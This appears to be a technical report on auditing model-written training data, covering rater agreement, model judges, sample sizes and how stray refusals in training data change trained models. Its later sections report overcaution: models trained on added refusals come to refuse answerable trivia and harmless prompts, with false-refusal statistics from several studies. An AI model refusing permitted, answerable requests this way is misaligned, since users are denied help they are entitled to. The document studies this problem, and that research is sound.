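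**Ratings bunched at the top of the scale.** Hussain and Nielbo's raters gave the encyclopedia answers an average of 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness to their sources, with an alpha of 0.01. An alpha this low means that the raters rarely marked down the same answers. Hussain and Nielbo instead explain that even perfectly consistent raters would score about 0 if nearly every item received the same rating. This is wrong, because if three raters all gave a 4 to the same five answers and a 5 to the other 95, alpha would be 1. It would fall to about −0.05 if each rater gave a 4 to five answers that the other two gave a 5.

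The average of the three ratings nevertheless correlated at 0.59 with a model judge's scores. That could happen if one rater gave most of the scores below 5 and the other two gave nearly everything a 5. Publishing each rater's average score would show whether this happened.

### What researchers do about disagreement

Researchers have several remedies for disagreement between raters, but none of the six studies ran the same task with and without one, so the evidence that these remedies help is indirect.

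The drug-discovery study suggests that a definition alone is not enough to make raters consistent. A short pilot would probably have shown that one expert flagged far more responses than another. The group could then have agreed on a rule and some examples, as Li and colleagues did for refusals.

A result from a model judge offers some support for showing raters examples. Granqvist and colleagues gave their judge graded examples drawn from a set of 20 responses. On ten other responses, its average match with the human labels rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The gain is equivalent to about five fewer one-step disagreements out of 40 grades, so it could be partly luck, and people may not learn from examples as a model does.

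Raters who know which response the researchers expect to be better may favour it. Chang and colleagues had instructed a model to produce conversations of different quality. They hid those instructions from the raters and showed each pair in random order. Blinding of this kind protects against bias but does not clarify a vague criterion, and their raters' alpha was still only 0.35.

Showing a rater the same response twice reveals how much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency. Granqvist and colleagues repeated five of their responses and compared each expert's two sets of grades. The grades matched 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The weighted kappa between different experts was not much lower, at 0.59, so much of their disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, which clearer rules might reduce but would not eliminate. This estimate is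 rough because only five responses were repeated. It also averages over all the criteria, and on scope the experts clearly applied different standards.

Chang and colleagues asked raters whether each choice was a guess, a leaning or certain. Alpha was 0.55 on the 41 pairs where all three raters were certain and 0.27 on the rest. An auditor could use such ratings to decide which items need a second look. However, two of the raters disagreed on 7 of the 22 pairs they were both certain about.

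**A third rater for disputes.** On a yes-or-no question, a third rater can label only the responses on which the first two disagree. This gives the same final labels as having all three raters label every response and taking the majority vote. If each rater is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it takes 23% fewer judgments. As with a panel of model judges, neither method corrects mistakes that the first two raters share.

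Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens*, used a stricter procedure. Two annotators decided which of two long responses was closer in meaning to another response. When they disagreed, a verifier reviewed the case and could send it back for new labels. The team discarded cases that had no consensus after three rounds. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but leaving out disputed cases makes a test easier, as it did for WildGuard.

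### The common test of a model judge

Human raters are slow and expensive. Ferraz and colleagues put the cost of one set of crowd labels for their 982 constraints at $300, compared with $8.30 for their best model judge. Before replacing people with a model, researchers commonly ask whether it agrees with people as closely as people agree with each other.

Ahmed and colleagues applied this test to three model judges. They calculated each of their three human annotators' average kappa with the other two annotators, then compared it to that annotator's average kappa with the judges.

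| | With the other annotators | With the model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Annotator 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Annotator 3 | −0.004 | 0.001 |

They conclude that the judges agree with each annotator as well as or better than the other people do. The averages support this, but the people barely agree with one another, so matching their level of agreement is little evidence of skill. A judge that marked every response compliant would have a kappa of exactly 0 with annotator 3, so it would also have scored higher than the other people on that row. The differences are also small for a sample of this size. If 80% of the responses complied, a 95% interval for a single kappa from 60 responses would extend about 0.36 either way.

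The test is even easier to pass when researchers measure agreement as a percentage. Suppose two careless raters each mark 20 of 100 responses as violations at random. They will agree on about 68 responses. A judge that approves everything will agree with each rater on 80, so it will appear better than a person even though it hasn't assessed any of the responses.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a percentage of this kind for a different task, labelling 17 types of error in 42 attempts by AI agents at reasoning problems. The model's labels matched those of two people 88.0% of the time on average, while the two people matched each other 86.8% of the time. If a typical error appeared in 7% of attempts, raters who assigned it at random at that rate would also agree about 87% of the time. The two percentages alone therefore can't show whether the model and the people found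 the same errors.

#### Comparing a judge with a majority vote

Granqvist and colleagues found that their best judge agreed with the five experts' majority vote more than the experts agreed with each other. They warn that this comparison is uneven, because a majority vote removes some of the individual experts' mistakes.

The advantage can be large. Suppose five raters and a judge are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and make independent mistakes. Two raters will agree on 68% of responses, but the judge will agree with the majority of raters on about 76%. The judge looks better than the people even though it is only as accurate. A judge that was right only about 70% of the time would agree with the majority on 68% of responses and would appear as good as a person.

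Comparisons between human raters and model judges can also favour the humans. Ferraz and colleagues measured agreement with a majority vote that included the crowd labels but not the model judge's. The two sets of crowd labels had kappas of 0.77 and 0.66 with that majority, while the best model judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had 0.50. Part of that gap arises because the crowd labels were being compared partly with themselves. Against the expert labels alone, the judge scored 0.58 and the weaker set of crowd labels scored 0.60.

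Their study includes a hypothetical judge that marks every constraint as met. Since 81.4% of the constraints were met, that judge would be right 81.4% of the time without finding any violations. They therefore also calculated F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, for the constraints that responses had failed to meet. The hypothetical judge scored 0, GPT-4 Turbo scored 65.5%, and the two sets of crowd labels scored 75.9% and 66.9%. On this measure, GPT-4 Turbo was about as good as the weaker crowd labels at finding violations.

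The figures that Ferraz and colleagues call Cohen's kappa may come from a different coefficient. Ferraz and colleagues report −0.09 for an imaginary judge that approves everything and −0.70 for one that rejects everything, but Cohen's kappa is always 0 for a judge that uses only one label. Both values fit a coefficient that pools the two raters' label rates, such as Scott's pi or Krippendorff's alpha.

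How the questions are designed also affects model judges. GPT-4 Turbo agreed more closely with the human majority when it wrote out its reasoning about one constraint at a time (0.50) than when it reasoned about all of a prompt's constraints together (0.36). This supports using checklists for model judges, although the two sets of instructions also contained different examples.

### The alternative annotator test

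Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a fairer comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human raters and works as follows:

1. The researcher sets one rater aside.
2. For each item, the researcher checks whose label is closer to those of the remaining raters, the judge's or that of the rater who was set aside. A tie counts as a win for both.
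3. The researcher compares the two shares of wins and gives the judge an allowance because it is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. The judge beats that rater if its share of wins, plus the allowance, is higher by a statistically significant margin.
5. The researcher repeats this for every rater. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

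The judge and the person are now measured against the same labels, which neither helped produce. The statistical test also guards against drawing conclusions from only a few items.

The test's result still depends on the raters and the sample. Suppose that 5% of responses violate their prompts' instructions and three careful raters are each right 95% of the time. If closeness is measured by simple matching, a judge that approves everything will win or tie on 95.7% of responses, and so will the rater who was set aside. Any allowance will therefore let the judge pass if the sample is large enough, even though it would never find a violation. Such a judge does even better when the raters flag responses at random.

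An auditor who wants to use a model to find violations should therefore report the result of this test along with the model's precision on violations and its recall, which is 0 for the judge that approves everything.

### Raters who use language models themselves

Comparing a model with people makes sense only if the people do their own work. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on recorded keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text.

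In a follow-up study, estimated language model use was about 30% when workers received no instructions about these models. Asking workers not to use them and disabling copy and paste cut this figure by about half.

Both studies asked workers to write text. Choosing between "complies" and "does not comply" takes one click, so workers have less to gain from a chatbot, unless they must read a long response or justify their choice. The estimates also date from 2023, and language models have since become much better and more widely used. For both reasons, the estimates don't show how many raters use models for labelling today.

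If raters copy their labels from a chatbot, agreement figures become misleading. Two workers who consult the same model may agree closely without either having read the response, and a model judge will appear to match human opinion when it is matching another model. Checking for copied text won't reveal copied labels if the raters submit only labels. An auditor could have some raters work under supervision and compare their labels with those of the remote workers.

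### What high agreement can hide

Researchers can raise agreement by choosing clear-cut items. LLMBar, a test set for model judges, contains 419 pairs of responses, each with one response that follows the instruction and one that does not. Zeng and colleagues selected the pairs by hand and reported in 2024 that expert annotators agreed 94% of the time. Clear answers are useful for testing judges because a wrong choice is then probably the judge's error. The 94% does not predict how well people would agree on ordinary generated data, where many responses follow the prompt only in part.

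Raters can also reach high agreement because they read a badly written rule the same way. Under one of the OpenAI guidelines that Ahmed and colleagues used, the model should help prevent imminent harm, but it should also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. In one test prompt, a user wrote that a friend was unconscious beside a pool and asked for CPR instructions. Three models gave detailed instructions, and all three model judges marked every response as a violation. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the guideline, since CPR could have saved the friend's life. The judges applied the text as written, but a developer who deleted these responses would lose the behaviour that the guideline was meant to encourage.

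Ferraz and colleagues used IFEval's automatic tests to check GPT-4's judgments of a smaller model's responses. They calculated one F1 score for the constraints that the responses met and another for those they didn't. GPT-4's average was 62.9% out of a possible 100%. GPT-4 is an old model, and current judges may do much better.

An auditor can test human raters the same way, by mixing in responses whose correct rating is known, such as messages that exceed a word limit by three words, and counting how many each rater gets right. Errors on these responses would show that a rater is careless or has misunderstood the rules, even if the other raters made the same errors. This check can't reveal a shared mistake about tone or relevance, because no program can supply the correct rating for those.

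## What published audits found, and how much a sample can show

In five published audits of generated data, people checked between 100 and 500 rows and accepted 54% to 98% of them. Two of the five relied on a single rater, and none gives an agreement figure alongside its result. Even if a random sample of 200 rows contains no refusals, the 10,000-row dataset it came from could contain about 150.

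### Five audits and a phrase search

For *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used the original GPT-3 to write 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples of them. One of the researchers then checked 200 randomly chosen instructions, with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited it in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%. The 95% interval for that last figure is about 47% to 61%, so the sample is too small to show whether most of the examples were sound.

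Generators have improved a lot since GPT-3, so the 54% is now mainly of historical interest, but the details of the audit are still useful. Judging by the percentages, about eight of the 200 outputs were acceptable responses to a faulty instruction or input, and an audit of responses alone would have passed them. The researcher also checked only one example per instruction, although some instructions had several, so the 54% is a share of instructions, and the share of valid rows could be different.

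Wang and colleagues did not count refusals separately, but they excluded instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", which removed many of the prompts that a text-only model would have to decline.

**When2Call.** Ross and colleagues inspected about 10% of their tool-calling data each time they revised the generator's prompts, checking 50 examples of each type against a list of faults they had seen in earlier versions. They report that 94% of answers and 82% of questions in the final version were acceptable.

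The paper's own counts, 3 faults in 150 answers and 9 in 100 questions, would make at least 98% of the answers and 91% of the questions acceptable. The paper's lower figures seem to come from adding the fault percentages of the separate types, each based on 50 examples, instead of averaging them. Elsewhere it gives 92% for questions.

All nine faults were among the 50 questions meant to be unanswerable with the available tools, a rate of 18%, with an interval from about 9% to 31%. Some of the nine referred to things the user had never mentioned, and others could be partly answered without a tool. Questions of this type teach a model when to decline, and the overall figure of 91% does not show that they most needed work.

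A team that revises its prompts until a sample looks good will tend to stop at a sample that happens to have fewer faults than the dataset as a whole. Reviewers who work from a checklist of old faults may also miss new ones. A fresh sample from the finished dataset, read first without the checklist, would guard against both problems.

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a refusal classifier of the same name partly on responses from several language models, which they had told either to refuse or to comply with each prompt. The models didn't always follow the instruction, so GPT-4 labelled what they had actually done. The team then had people label 500 items and compared GPT-4's labels with the majority vote. The two matched on 95% of items for whether the response was a refusal, 92% for whether the prompt was harmful and 82% for whether the response was harmful.

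With 500 items, the interval for the refusal labels is fairly narrow, at 93% to 97%. The design called for matched refusals and compliant responses, so if about half the sample were refusals, 95% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.90. Even so, a 5% mismatch would affect about 1,800 of the 35,642 prompt-response pairs the team later selected.

Not every mismatch is a GPT-4 error. On a separate test set, three annotators had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72 for refusals but only 0.50 for harmful responses, so many of the disputed harm labels may be for responses that people also disagree about.

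In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 28,683 rows for evaluating models, but they generated it in a similar way to model-written training data. Each row pairs a response that meets every requirement of its prompt with one that breaks a chosen few. One model wrote the responses, and another checked them and sent back any that failed.

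People reviewed 100 randomly chosen rows and agreed with the pipeline on 92%. The check was demanding because the first response had to meet every requirement and the second had to break exactly the chosen ones. The confidence interval is 85% to 96%, so between about 1,000 and 4,400 of the rows could be wrong. Reviewing more rows would have been a lot of work, since they average 11,566 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 100 of them come to more than a million.

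*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) generated training data for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. A program clicked on buttons and menus, and for each click, a language model wrote an instruction that the click would carry out. The model could decline if it couldn't infer a sensible goal.

One reviewer checked 180 instructions drawn at random from 206,281 and judged 97.8% of them sound, meaning that the request was legitimate and pointed to a single, sufficiently visible target. The reviewer also checked 120 instructions chosen to cover particular kinds of example, and judged 94.7% of all 300 sound. These percentages imply that 176 of the 180 random instructions were judged sound, but only 108 of the 120 chosen ones, or 90%.

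Only the random sample gives a direct estimate for the dataset. Its interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so the dataset could contain between 1,300 and 11,500 unsound instructions. The added examples help find weaknesses, but the 94.7% depends on how many of them the team chose to include. Gurbuz and colleagues sensibly report both figures and explain how they drew each sample.

The same reviewer checked the labels that the system had attached to buttons, text and other items on 140 screens, and found 99.84% of 16,487 labels correct. A second look at 29 previously inspected screens found 3,121 items with a label and 30 without one. Missing labels were about six times as common as wrong ones. An audit of generated text also misses rows that the generation program dropped.

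In *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023) had ChatGPT write questions and answers based on school and university courses. They searched the text for phrases such as "As an AI" and removed the matching rows, 1% to 2% of the data, but did not check a sample. A separate filter compared each question with Wikipedia passages and removed 40% to 50% of the rows as irrelevant.

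Refusals were therefore a small part of what the team threw away. But 1% to 2% is only the share that the search caught, and phrase searches make errors, so the true share could be quite different.

### What the audits report

| Audit | Rows checked | Raters | Accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all parts valid | 200 | 1 | 54% | 47–61% |
| Ross and colleagues, answers | 150 | Not given | 98% (from counts) | 94–99.6% |
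| Ross and colleagues, questions | 100 | Not given | 91% (from counts) | 84–96% |
| Rao and colleagues, refusal labels | 500 | Majority vote | 95% | 93–97% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues, pairs of responses | 100 | Not given with the result | 92% | 85–96% |
| Gurbuz and colleagues, random instructions | 180 | 1 | 97.8% | 94–99% |

The intervals are calculated from the published figures, with the checked rows treated as a random sample. That is only approximately true for When2Call, where the researchers took equal numbers of each type.

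The percentages can't be used to rank the datasets, because each team had its own definition of an acceptable row. Kappa between raters also can't be calculated when only one person rated the data. If the researcher who checked the GPT-3 data was unusually strict, 54% is too low, and readers couldn't tell from the audit.

None of the five gives a refusal rate, instruction adherence and kappa for the same training data. The OpenOrca study by Glass and Miron comes closer, with a noncompliance rate and a kappa, but it does not measure whether responses followed length or format constraints.

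Researchers sometimes document their checks of test results much more fully than their checks of training data. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite chatbot responses in a warmer or colder tone and trained models on the rewrites. To validate the scoring of the trained models' answers, two of the researchers labelled 235 outputs and reported a kappa of 0.92. The researchers also reviewed 100 rewritten training responses, but they don't say how many had faults.

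### The refusals in "Cannot or Should Not?"

The five audits provide little information about why a generator refused. Von Recum and colleagues collected refusals from public training datasets and sorted them by their grounds. Of their 16 categories, 14 are grounds for refusing and two are for responses that comply, including translations and other reworkings of text the user supplied.

| Group | Ground for refusing | Invented request |
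|---|---|---|
| Should not | The developer's rules forbid it | A user asks a bank's chatbot for a soup recipe. |
| | The law | "Help me forge a parking permit." |
| | Dangerous information | "How do I make a poison gas?" |
| | Intellectual property | "Type out the whole of this new novel." |
| | Privacy | "What illnesses has my neighbour had?" |
| | Explicit or offensive content | "Write an obscene poem about my boss." |
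| Cannot | Wrong medium | "Hum me a tune." |
| | Lack of skill | "Multiply these two 40-digit numbers in your head." |
| | Events after the training data ends | "Who won last night's match?" |
| | Nobody knows the answer | "What was Cleopatra's favourite joke?" |
| | Absent from the training data | "What did my village newsletter print in May 1911?" |
| | Missing context | "Correct the mistakes in my letter." (No letter follows.) |
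| | No personal opinions or tastes | "Which cheese do you like best?" |
| | False premise | "When did Norway land on the Moon?" |

Eight people shared the work of correcting GPT-4o's proposed labels for the 8,650 rows mentioned earlier. They could give a refusal more than one label. After correction, 72.4% of rows had one label and 25.5% had two.

Von Recum and colleagues suspect that raters used second labels too rarely because the incentives rewarded completing more rows. The raters could also record their confidence, but they seldom changed the default of 100, and the team discarded those scores.

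GPT-4o's proposed labels are another reason for caution. On the 501 rows that four people labelled without suggestions, GPT-4o's category matched the majority's only 51% of the time. Those rows were harder than average, but a person who accepted most of GPT-4o's suggestions would probably have accepted many that other people would reject.

Krippendorff's alpha for pairs of the four raters ranged from 0.42 to 0.59. All four agreed on a single category for 27% of the rows. They used at least four different categories between them for 10.2% of the rows.

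These figures measure agreement on why a model refused, which is harder to judge than whether it refused. A reply such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is plainly a refusal but gives no reason, so raters must guess one from the prompt. The team had also picked the rows for variety, which brought in many unusual cases. The low alphas are therefore weak evidence about how well people recognise refusals, but they are a reason to use fewer categories when auditing the causes. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that some users might merge the four categories for missing information.

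#### Why the counts are not refusal rates

| Public dataset | Refusals collected |
|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 4,894 |
| OpenOrca | 1,315 |
| Natural Instructions | 1,182 |
| ShareGPT | 884 |
| Alpaca | 120 |
| Dolly | 27 |

The counts depend heavily on how the team searched. They began with some known refusals and converted every response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then looked for responses with embeddings close to those of the known refusals, had a language model verify the best candidates, and repeated the process for a fixed number of rounds. A different number of rounds would have produced different totals.

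OpenOrca shows how far such a count can be from the total. Glass and Miron's model judge consistently labeled 1.28% of its rows noncompliant, or about 54,000. The embedding search collected 1,315, about one-fortieth as many. The definitions differ, since von Recum and colleagues excluded responses that neither answer nor explicitly decline, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

Some datasets also contain few refusals because their creators had already removed them. Von Recum and colleagues note that an unbiased picture would require many people to label a large random sample, which they considered infeasible.

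### How much a random sample can show

An auditor who reads 200 random responses and finds no refusals might conclude that the dataset has none. But if 1.5% of the responses were refusals, a random sample of 200 would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. In general, if a share $p$ of the rows are refusals, the probability that a random sample of $n$ rows contains none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the largest refusal rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding no refusals. The "rule of three" approximates this rate by dividing 3 by the number of rows checked.

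| Rows checked, no refusals found | Upper limit on refusal rate | Refusals in 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 150 |
| 400 | 0.75% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

The estimate is also imprecise when the sample does contain refusals. In the earlier example of 10,000 responses with 300 refusals, a random sample of 400 would contain 12 refusals on average. If the developer found 12, the estimate would be 3%, with an interval from about 1.6% to 5.2%, or 160 to 520 refusals in the full set.

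The number of rows checked matters far more than the share of the dataset they represent. For the GPT-3 data, the margin of error on the 54% is plus or minus 6.9 percentage points. If the dataset had contained only 10,000 instructions instead of 52,445, the margin would have been 6.8 points. A claim that 10% of the data was checked is therefore hard to interpret without the row count, since checking 10% of 500 rows (50 rows) is much weaker than checking 1% of 100,000 (1,000 rows).

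Like the intervals for kappa, these don't account for rater mistakes or for rows that resemble one another. For example, the 16,487 screen labels in the DeskForge audit came from only 140 screens, and a fault in how the system handled one application could have affected many labels.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged rows separately

When refusals are rare, two-stage sampling makes better use of the raters' time than a simple random sample. A phrase search divides the whole dataset into flagged and unflagged rows, and people then label a random sample from each group.

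Suppose a search flags 300 of 10,000 responses. Raters check 100 of the flagged responses and find 90 refusals. They also check 400 unflagged responses and find four refusals.

| | Rows in dataset | Rows checked | Refusals found | Estimated refusals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 90 | 270 | 247–285 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 400 | 4 | 97 | 26–246 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 94 | 367 | about 290–520 |

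Applying each sample's rate to its own group gives an estimated 270 refusals among the 300 flagged rows (90%) and 97 among the 9,700 unflagged rows (1%). Pooling the samples would greatly overstate the refusal rate, at 94 in 500 rows, or 18.8%, because flagged rows make up a fifth of the sample but only 3% of the dataset.

If the developer deletes all 300 flagged rows, they will lose about 30 good responses and leave about 97 refusals in the data, though that second number could plausibly be as high as 250. The search's estimated recall is 270 out of 367, or 74%, but it could be anywhere from about 52% to 91%.

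The standard error of the total is about 49 refusals, compared with about 84 for a simple random sample of 500 rows. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so checking all 300 flagged rows would reduce the standard error only to 48. If the raters instead checked 1,600 unflagged rows and found 16 refusals, the estimate would still be 97, but the interval would narrow to about 55–160.

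In the unflagged group, a rater who wrongly calls one acceptable response in 100 a refusal will report about four refusals in 400 rows even if there are none, so the four refusals in the example could all be errors. A second rater should recheck them, mixed in with acceptable rows so that the labels are not obvious. This will catch false alarms, but finding refusals that the first rater missed also requires rereading some of the other 396 rows.

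### Correcting a count for a detector's errors

An auditor may have a count from a detector that labelled every row, together with estimates of how often it errs. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening, where the share of people who test positive differs from the share who are ill. In terms of refusals, the formula is

$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{f - a}{r - a}$$

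where $f$ is the share of all rows that the detector flags, $r$ is its recall, and $a$ is its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable rows that it flags.

For example, a model judge might flag 500 of 10,000 responses (5%) as refusals. If its recall is 90% and it wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, the estimated prevalence of refusals is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%, which is about 341 responses. About 307 of the 500 flagged responses would be refusals, and the other 193 would be acceptable.

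The correction works only if the error rates apply to the dataset being audited. Suppose the auditor in the two-stage example, whose search flagged 3% of rows, had skipped the labelling and borrowed error rates from published tests of phrase searches. The cybersecurity study by Campbell and colleagues found a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 27%, so the corrected prevalence would be −36%. With the recall of 56% and false-alarm rate of 3.8% from the biosecurity study by Quan and colleagues, it would be −1.5%.

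A negative prevalence is impossible, and it arises here because, at either of the borrowed false-alarm rates, false alarms alone should have made the search flag more than 3% of the rows. A negative result at least shows the auditor that something is wrong. If the borrowed rate is closer to the true one, the estimate can be believable but still badly off. With a recall of 74%, a search that flags 3% of rows implies a prevalence of 3.7% if its false-alarm rate is 0.3%, but only 1.4% if that rate is 2%. When refusals are rare, the auditor needs to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which takes a large sample of acceptable responses from the same dataset.

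The formula also becomes unreliable as recall approaches the false-alarm rate. When the two are equal, the detector flags refusals and acceptable responses equally often, so its flags carry no information and the formula's denominator is zero. Even when the correction works well, it improves only the count and can't identify which of the 500 flagged rows are the 193 false alarms.

An interval for the corrected figure has to account for the uncertainty in both error rates. Auditors who have labelled random samples of flagged and unflagged rows from their own dataset don't need the formula, because the two-stage calculation gives the prevalence directly.

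### Deleting refusals changes what remains

Refusals tend to cluster in certain topics and styles, so deleting them changes the mix of the remaining data, though developers often treat deletion as simple cleaning.

The study of warm and cold models is an example, although it concerns answers to test questions, not training data. Ibrahim and colleagues used a phrase search to find refusals and excluded them before calculating error rates on most of the tests. Each version of Llama-70B gave about 14,000 answers on MedQA, a set of medical questions. The search flagged 633 answers from the original, 50 from the warm version and 710 from the cold one.

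Suppose the original and warm versions were each wrong on 20% of the answers left after refusals were deleted. They would appear equally reliable. But if refusals counted as failures, the original would fail on 23.6% of all questions and the warm version on 20.3%, a difference of about three percentage points. That is too large to ignore, but it would not account for the main finding, since warmth training raised the error rate on MedQA by an average of 8.6 points across the study's five models.

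The direction of the effect is hard to predict. The warm version of Mistral-Small had more flagged answers than the original on every test, including 147 against 14 on the trivia questions. For Qwen-32B, warmth training raised the count on the medical and trivia questions but lowered it on a test of common misconceptions.

Some of these differences may come from style. The search looked for "i can't", which also appears in sympathetic remarks such as "I can't imagine how worrying this must be". A model with a warm tone is more likely to write such remarks, whether or not it goes on to answer.

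Ibrahim and colleagues did keep the refusals in one test, on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and counted them as correct. Declining to promote a falsehood is a good outcome in that test, so deleting the refusals would have removed some of the models' successes.

Training data can shift in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts are about health, and half of the 300 flagged responses answer those prompts. Deleting the flagged rows removes 15% of the health examples but less than 2% of the rest. If many flags are false alarms, the dataset may also lose a whole kind of acceptable text, such as letters that politely turn down a request. Comparing the topics of the deleted rows with those of the full dataset would reveal such losses.

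Generating new responses to the same prompts preserves the mix of topics, but it can add refusals that the search misses. In the two-stage example, the search caught refusals to about 270 prompts. Suppose the generator refuses these prompts half the time on each attempt, and the search catches 74% of those refusals. If the developer keeps regenerating until the search finds nothing, about 56 of the 270 prompts will end up with a refusal it missed. The dataset will then contain about 153 hidden refusals instead of 97, and a final run of the search will find none of them. To find them, people would have to read a random sample of the replacements.

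## Whether refusals and poor responses left in the data change the trained model

Refusals in training data can make a model refuse questions it would otherwise answer. In one experiment, this happened after researchers added about 200 refusals to some 52,000 examples. Filtering out responses that were wrong or ignored instructions improved the trained model in some experiments but brought little or no gain in others. In all of the refusal experiments, the researchers added the refusals on purpose, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect of refusals that a generator produces by accident.

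### How the experiments work

Researchers take a base model, which has learned from general text but not yet from examples of how to respond, and train copies of it on datasets with different numbers of flawed rows. They then give every copy the same test prompts. For example, a team could train one copy on 10,000 harmless prompts with good answers, and another on the same prompts with 100 of the answers replaced by refusals. If the second copy refuses more of the test prompts, the 100 refusals are the likely cause.

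Replacing answers with refusals keeps the prompts and the number of rows the same. If the team added 100 refusals instead, the second copy would also get more training. If it deleted 100 rows, the copy would lose the topics they covered. Both copies have to start from the same base model because some models already refuse more than others. The team also has to keep one definition of a refusal, since a definition that counts more responses as refusals raises the measured rate by itself. Training involves chance, so a small difference between two copies may disappear when the team repeats the run.

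### Refusals of one kind of question spread to others

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to refuse one kind of question makes it refuse other kinds. The researchers gave a language model news articles from after its training data ended and had it write questions about them, such as one about Australia's unemployment rate "last month". The model then wrote a short refusal for each question, explaining that the answer required current information. These refusals were included on purpose, since a model that can't look up the news should decline such questions.

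The team added different shares of the roughly 2,000 refusals to Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 model-written examples with very few refusals, and trained Llama-3 8B on each mixture.

| Share of the refusals used | Refusals added | Share of all training rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20 | 0.04% |
| 5% | about 100 | 0.2% |
| 10% | about 200 | 0.4% |
| 50% | about 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 100% | about 2,000 | 3.7% |

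The refusal rate rose from about 0% to about 15% on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and from about 40% to about 50% on requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as a false premise or a missing detail. Jain and colleagues show the rates at each step only on a graph, but they note that both had already risen with 200 refusals.

The trivia result is the clearer sign of harm, because those questions have answers and every refusal is unwanted. The other increase may be an improvement. Adding refusals enlarged the datasets by less than 4%, so extra training is unlikely to explain either result.

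**Similar but answerable questions.** For every refusal, the team then added a similar question that the model could answer, about an event within its training period and with an exact date. With these in the data, refusals of other kinds of question did not increase. The models in this comparison had also learned to begin each response with a marker showing whether it was a refusal or an answer. The marker alone limited the spread of refusals to other kinds of question, but it became less effective as the number of refusals in the data grew.

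The prompt for writing the look-alikes' answers allowed the generator to make up information, so the trained model may have learned to invent facts instead of refusing. A developer should not copy this part of the prompt.

In a larger experiment, Jain and colleagues added about 10,000 deliberate refusals of many kinds to UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations. They tested the trained models on 379 answerable prompts that resembled ones a model should decline. Adding the refusals raised the refusal rate on these prompts from 1.3% to 31.8%. When the training data also included about 1,000 similar prompts with answers, the rate fell to 18.2%. The average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed between 61% and 62% throughout, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the change.

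Developers often train a model first on example responses and then on pairs of better and worse responses, and stray refusals may do more damage in the first stage. When the team added about 2,000 refusals to the first-stage data, the refusal rate on questions about current events rose from 12% to 67%. When they added them to the second-stage data instead, the rate was only 22%, even though that dataset was less than a third of the size.

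*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) added 1,300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with safe answers and no refusals, to 12,000 ordinary training examples. Llama-3 8B then gave a useful response to 99% of the harmless prompts in the paper's test set, up from 57% before the addition. The test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, which probably made the test easier. On OR-Bench, an independent set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the rate rose from 45% to 65%. The model remained at least as safe on four sets of harmful requests.

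### Safety refusals and false refusals

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, added 100, 200 or 500 refusals of harmful requests to sets of 1,000 ordinary examples. The ordinary examples came from Alpaca and from Dolly and LIMA, two collections that people had written or selected. They trained four base models on each mixture and measured how often the models refused the harmless prompts in XSTest. The table shows averages across the four models.

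| Refusals added to 1,000 examples | Alpaca | Dolly | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| 100 | 21% | 14% | 10% |
| 200 | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| 500 | 30% | 15% | 13% |

The first 100 refusals tripled the rate of false refusals with Alpaca but made little difference with LIMA, and it isn't clear why. The results for single models are also erratic. Gemma-2-9B, trained on Alpaca, refused 36% of the harmless prompts after 200 refusals but only 28% after 500. XSTest has just 250 harmless prompts, so a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about six points.

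These refusals also had a benefit that stray refusals would not have. For Llama-3.1-8B with Alpaca, the first 100 raised the refusal rate on harmful requests from 38% to 82% and the false refusal rate from 9% to 22%. The next 400 raised the refusal rate on harmful requests by only nine more points, but the false refusal rate by twelve.

An and colleagues also trained models on the responses alone, without the prompts. False refusals still increased, from 10% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B after training on 500 refusals, so a model can learn to refuse more often from the text of the refusals. That text did contain hints about the prompts, because each refusal explained what was wrong with the request.

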